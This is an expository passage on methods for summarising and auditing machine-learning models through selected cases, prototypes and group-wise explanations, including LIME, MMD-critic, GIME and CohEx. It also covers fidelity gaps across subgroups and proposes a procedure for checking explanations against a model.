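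Correctly measuring how groups of training examples affect a model doesn't guarantee an explanation of its errors or a way to predict its outputs on new inputs. For example, an analyst could retrain an X-ray network without one hospital's scans and measure how the output changes for every test patient. The measurements wouldn't explain errors that have other causes or provide a rule for predicting the network's output on the next patient.

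### Choosing a few cases to represent a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) was a major influence on the idea of summarising a model by a few well-chosen cases. Its method, LIME, explains one prediction by altering the input in many small ways and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. To explain the whole model, the paper adds a procedure called submodular pick, which chooses B explained predictions for a person who has time to look at only B of them.

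The procedure starts with a table W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. The importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = √(sum of Wᵢⱼ over all cases i).

The coverage of a set of cases V is the sum of Iⱼ over every feature that appears in at least one explanation in V. The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage.

Here is an invented example with four patients and three features:

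| | Metal token | Lung opacity | ECG cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

The procedure is greedy, adding the case that increases coverage most at each step. Patients 1 and 2 tie at 3.15, so suppose it takes patient 1. Patients 2 and 3 would then add nothing, while patient 4 would add 1, so the two chosen cases are patients 1 and 4. Like the greedy search for information gain, this search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible score.

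Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The two forests in a pair had almost the same accuracy on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data, because the researchers had planted ten misleading features. A simulated user, who distrusted any planted feature that appeared in an explanation, chose the better forest more often when shown cases selected by submodular pick than when shown random cases. The advantage was largest when the user saw only a few cases.

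This is good evidence that the choice of cases matters, but the procedure chooses cases to cover the model's features, which doesn't ensure that they cover its behaviour. If the metal token raised patient 1's score and lowered patient 2's, the table would be the same, and a person who saw only patient 1 would not learn that the token can also lower a score. The objective also ignores the correct labels, so it does not prioritise cases the model gets wrong.

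*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generates hundreds of simple local models and keeps a few. It counts an input as covered if at least one of the models it keeps comes within a set tolerance of the original model's output. For several datasets, five local models had about the same average error on test data as the full set of 500.

Their results on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, show that higher coverage doesn't guarantee closer agreement. A single linear model for the whole dataset was within the tolerance for only about 60% of the points, fewer than the sets of local models covered. But it had a lower average error on test data than even the full set of local models.

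A likely reason is that coverage uses the best local model for each input, and finding the best one requires knowing the original model's output. For a new input, someone has to choose a local model before knowing that output. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the one assigned to the nearest training point, which may not be the best one.

### Prototypes of the data and prototypes of the model

Another way to summarise a model is to show examples without feature explanations. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposes MMD-critic, a method that selects prototypes, which are typical of the data, and criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

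The method chooses prototypes that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It requires a similarity score for every pair of points, usually between 0 and 1. As Jitkrittum (2017) sets out in slides on the paper, the squared discrepancy is

average similarity between pairs of data points − 2 × average similarity between data points and prototypes + average similarity between pairs of prototypes.

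The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many data points, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

Suppose a dataset has ten X-rays: four front views, four side views and two from a portable machine. Let the similarity be 1 for two scans of the same kind (including a scan and itself) and 0 otherwise. The squared discrepancy for two prototypes is then:

| Prototypes | Squared discrepancy |
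|---|---|
| One front view and one side view | 0.36 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.06 |
| One front view and one portable scan | 0.36 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.26 |
| Two front views | 0.36 − 0.80 + 1.00 = 0.56 |

The best pair of prototypes includes no portable scan. The method finds criticisms using the witness function, which is a point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. This value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for front and side views and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for portable scans. The method selects points where the value is far from zero, with an extra term that favours variety, so the first criticism is a portable scan. With three prototypes instead of two, the best set has one scan of each kind, so a portable scan becomes a prototype. Whether an example counts as typical therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the analyst allows.

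MMD-critic also builds its set of prototypes greedily. The usual 63% guarantee applies under certain conditions, but the ones in Jitkrittum's slides are very strict. For a dataset of 1,000 points, they require the similarity between any two different points to be at most about a billionth of a point's similarity to itself.

This calculation doesn't require a model. Suppose one network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and another from the metal token. If the similarity score uses only the pixels, the prototypes and criticisms are the same for both networks. These examples may describe the X-rays well, but they can't show how the networks differ.

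Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes on handwritten digits with a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar prototype. They compared its answers with the correct labels, so the test measures how well the prototypes represent the data, not how well they represent a particular network. In a two-class task, a network and a prototype classifier that are each right on 90% of cases may agree on as few as 80%, because their errors may be on different cases.

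Only a small change is needed to score the prototypes against a model:

1. Label each prototype with the model's prediction instead of the correct label.
2. Find the most similar prototype for each held-out input.
3. Count how often that prototype's label matches the model's prediction for the input.

In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) used this test for random forests on six datasets. They treated two cases as similar if the forest's trees often sorted them into the same final branches, so the prototypes reflected the forest and not only the data. With one standard selection method, the nearest prototype matched the forest's prediction on 79.8% of test cases for wine quality and on all of them for breast cancer. The best of three simple models trained to imitate the forest matched it on 70.5% and 94.7%. The prototypes also did better on the other four datasets.

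These figures overstate how well the prototypes match the forest, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement on the test data. The comparison also favours the prototypes because finding the nearest one requires running the new case through the forest. A person with only the list of prototypes would probably predict the forest's output less accurately.

### Explanations fitted to groups

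Submodular pick chooses among explanations that LIME fitted to single cases, without checking how well they match the model on other cases. *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead presents GIME, which divides the inputs into K groups and fits one linear explanation to each, optimising the explanations' agreement with the model over the whole dataset.

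Each group k has a linear model gₖ and a direction φₖ that defines where the explanation applies. The probability that an input x belongs to group k is proportional to

exp(τ φₖ · x/‖x‖),

so x most likely belongs to the group whose direction is closest to its own. The number τ sets how sharp the boundaries are. GIME then minimises

sum over inputs xᵢ and groups k of P(k given xᵢ) × (squared error of gₖ on altered copies of xᵢ),

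plus penalties that keep the explanations and the group definitions simple. It alternates between two steps, adjusting the groups while the explanations stay fixed and refitting the explanations while the groups stay fixed.

GIME defines its groups using only an input's features, so a user can choose an explanation for a new input without knowing the model's output. The coverage measure in *ExplainReduce* doesn't allow this. For a model that predicts cars' fuel consumption, GIME formed four groups. The largest, with 43% of the cars, contained American cars with many cylinders. The model's predictions depended less on the cars' features in this group than in the other three.

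Gao and colleagues compared GIME with other ways of producing the same number of explanations. The table shows how often the explanation chose the same class as BERT, the language model being explained.

| Task | LIME with submodular pick | Cluster the inputs, then explain | Explain, then cluster the explanations | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.6% | 63.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 66.4% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 76.8% |
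| Newsgroup posts | 67.2% | 68.6% | 77.0% | 80.8% |

Learning the groups and explanations together clearly helps on two of the three tasks. On three datasets of numerical features, GIME's error was 15% to 19% lower than the best alternative's. But agreement with BERT is still modest, since GIME's explanations are wrong about roughly one in five of BERT's two-way choices. The researchers measured this agreement on altered copies of the test texts, so the figures may differ for the original texts.

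On the newsgroup posts, adding explanations raised agreement at first, but agreement fell slowly beyond 15 explanations. Agreement was also higher for inputs that clearly belonged to one group, so a method can raise its agreement by leaving out the others. A report should therefore give both the agreement and the share of inputs included.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such groups cohorts and optimises a different quantity. It starts from local feature importance, a list of scores for each case, and explains a cohort by averaging its members' lists. Its main loss is the average squared distance between each member's list and that average. A low loss means that the members have similar explanations, but those explanations may not match the model, because a faulty method that returned the same list for every case would have a loss of zero.

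Meng and colleagues also address a problem with averaging existing explanations. Methods such as SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its features, compare each case with a background dataset. If that dataset includes cases outside the cohort, the model's behaviour on them affects the cohort's explanation. CohEx therefore recomputes each cohort's scores using only its members, forms new cohorts from the new scores, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

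To test whether this works, the researchers altered the model's outputs at random outside a cohort and measured how much the cohort's explanation changed. It shouldn't change at all. These are the results for a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, with lower figures better in the first two columns:

| Method | Spread of explanations within cohorts | Change caused by behaviour outside | Similarity of cohorts between runs |
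|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| CohEx without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx is much better at keeping outside behaviour from affecting the explanations. Its lower spread is harder to interpret, because recomputing changes the scores being measured. SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction for the background data. Within a cohort of similar cases, that difference is often smaller, so the scores and their spread may shrink even if the cohorts are no better. On handwritten digits, CohEx's advantage in spread over the best rival was far smaller than the variation between runs.

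The problem in the last column is more serious for anyone judging a whole model, because two analysts who run CohEx on the same model and data may get quite different cohorts. Neither should treat the cohort boundaries as facts about the model.

### A good average can hide a badly explained group

Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out patients had their X-rays on ordinary machines and 50 on portable ones. The figures are invented.

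| Patients | Number | Stand-in agrees with the network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Portable machine | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The stand-in mispredicts the network's output for most of the 50 patients with portable scans, despite its high overall agreement. Even if it were wrong about all 50, overall agreement would still be 93.1%.

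Agreement also depends on which inputs the analyst averages over. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average of (g(X) − f(X))², where f is the model, g is the stand-in and X comes from a stated distribution of inputs. At a hospital where half the patients have portable scans, the stand-in above would agree with the network only 69% of the time. The paper also stresses that this measure compares the stand-in with the model and not with real outcomes, so a stand-in that agrees perfectly with a model also repeats its errors.

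Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity but warn that the reverse doesn't hold. Global fidelity does imply local fidelity if the stand-in matches the model on every input. But a stand-in that matches the model well on average can still match it poorly on some groups of inputs, as the patients with portable scans show.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured such gaps on real data. One measure is the overall agreement minus the agreement for the worst-explained group, which would be 55.1 percentage points for the invented patients. Another is the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups, which would be 58 points.

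They explained neural networks with LIME and with two stand-ins for the whole model: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between overall agreement and agreement in the worst-explained group.

| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
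| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Large gaps don't always occur, but an analyst has to measure them to rule them out. Overall agreement was above 85% for every local explanation method, including LIME on the law students.

The worst-explained group isn't always a minority. For LIME on the income data, the sexes differed by 20.6 points, but the worse-explained sex was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the data.

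SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its scores are built to add up to the model's prediction for the case being explained. The lack of gaps therefore isn't evidence that SHAP explains every group equally well. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, as people often do to keep explanations readable.

Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's linear models got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the decision trees' training data didn't reliably help. The researchers also retrained the law-school network to treat racial groups more equally. The tree's average gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points when they measured agreement by accuracy, but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points when they used AUC.

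Gaps also matter to anyone who uses a stand-in to check whether a model is fair. Suppose the network calls 30 of the patients with portable scans ill and the stand-in calls all 30 healthy. The stand-in then understates, by 60 percentage points, the share of this group that the network calls ill. If the 30 disagreements were split evenly in each direction, the shares would match, but the stand-in would still be wrong about most of the group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a stand-in gives the right difference in positive predictions between two groups if its average signed error is the same in both. An auditor should therefore report both the signed error and the rate of agreement.

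### A procedure for judging a model

The following checks keep agreement, coverage and training effects separate.

The analyst should first set aside inputs that play no part in choosing prototypes, groups or settings. These held-out inputs should resemble the cases the model will be used on, with extra examples from rare groups. The analyst can correct for the extra examples by weighting the groups by their real frequency when calculating the overall figure. With 50 patients, the 40% agreement above has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and with 500 it would be about 4.

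**2. Agreement in each subgroup.** For each subgroup, the report should give the number of cases and how often the stand-in agrees with the network, and compare that rate with a trivial stand-in's. If the network calls 95% of patients healthy, a rule that calls everyone healthy agrees with it 95% of the time, almost as often as the stand-in in the example. The subgroups should include those defined by recorded attributes, such as hospital and scanner, and those found by clustering.

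**3. The analyst can count the errors that the groups cover.** The analyst should finalize the groups before assigning new errors to them. Suppose the groups contain 80 of 100 new errors and 400 of 2,000 new inputs. They cover 80% of the errors with 20% of the inputs, which is four times as many errors as random groups of the same size would cover on average. The share of inputs matters because the analyst could cover every error by making the groups larger. A person should then read a random sample of the 20 errors outside the groups, because the display doesn't show them.

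**4. Retraining without a sample of the groups.** The sample should be random, since the most striking groups are the most likely to have overestimated effects. The analyst can run each retrained model on every held-out input, and so check the estimates on thousands of outputs without further training. These checks aren't independent, however, because the outputs all come from the same few training runs. If ten randomly chosen groups all pass, up to about a quarter of the remaining groups could still fail, at the 95% confidence level.

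**5. Reporting the results separately.** In a single score, good agreement could make up for poor coverage. The right minimum for each check depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict the model's outputs needs high agreement in every subgroup. An engineer looking for bad training data doesn't need a stand-in but does need the retraining checks.

### Inputs unlike any tested

A stand-in can match a model on every tested input and still differ from it on others. The nearest-prototype stand-in for the five-point regression matches the line at x = 1 and x = 2, the only inputs in the training data. At x = 10 the line predicts 10, but the nearest prototype is A, so the stand-in predicts 2.

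A stand-in can match some models on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest into a single decision tree with exactly the same outputs, though the tree may be too large for a person to read. Deciding whether some simpler tree matches the forest on every input is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

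Otherwise, the analyst can test only a sample of inputs. If a stand-in agrees with the model on all 300 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1%. That limit holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample. For example, testing Zech and colleagues' network on more scans from its training hospitals would not have revealed its poor performance in Indiana.

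An analyst can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model on unusual inputs, such as scans from other hospitals, scans with the metal token in a different corner, or inputs with features that rarely occur together. But someone has to think of each variation. If a network misclassifies only images with a particular small pattern, and no test image contains that pattern, the network can pass every check above.
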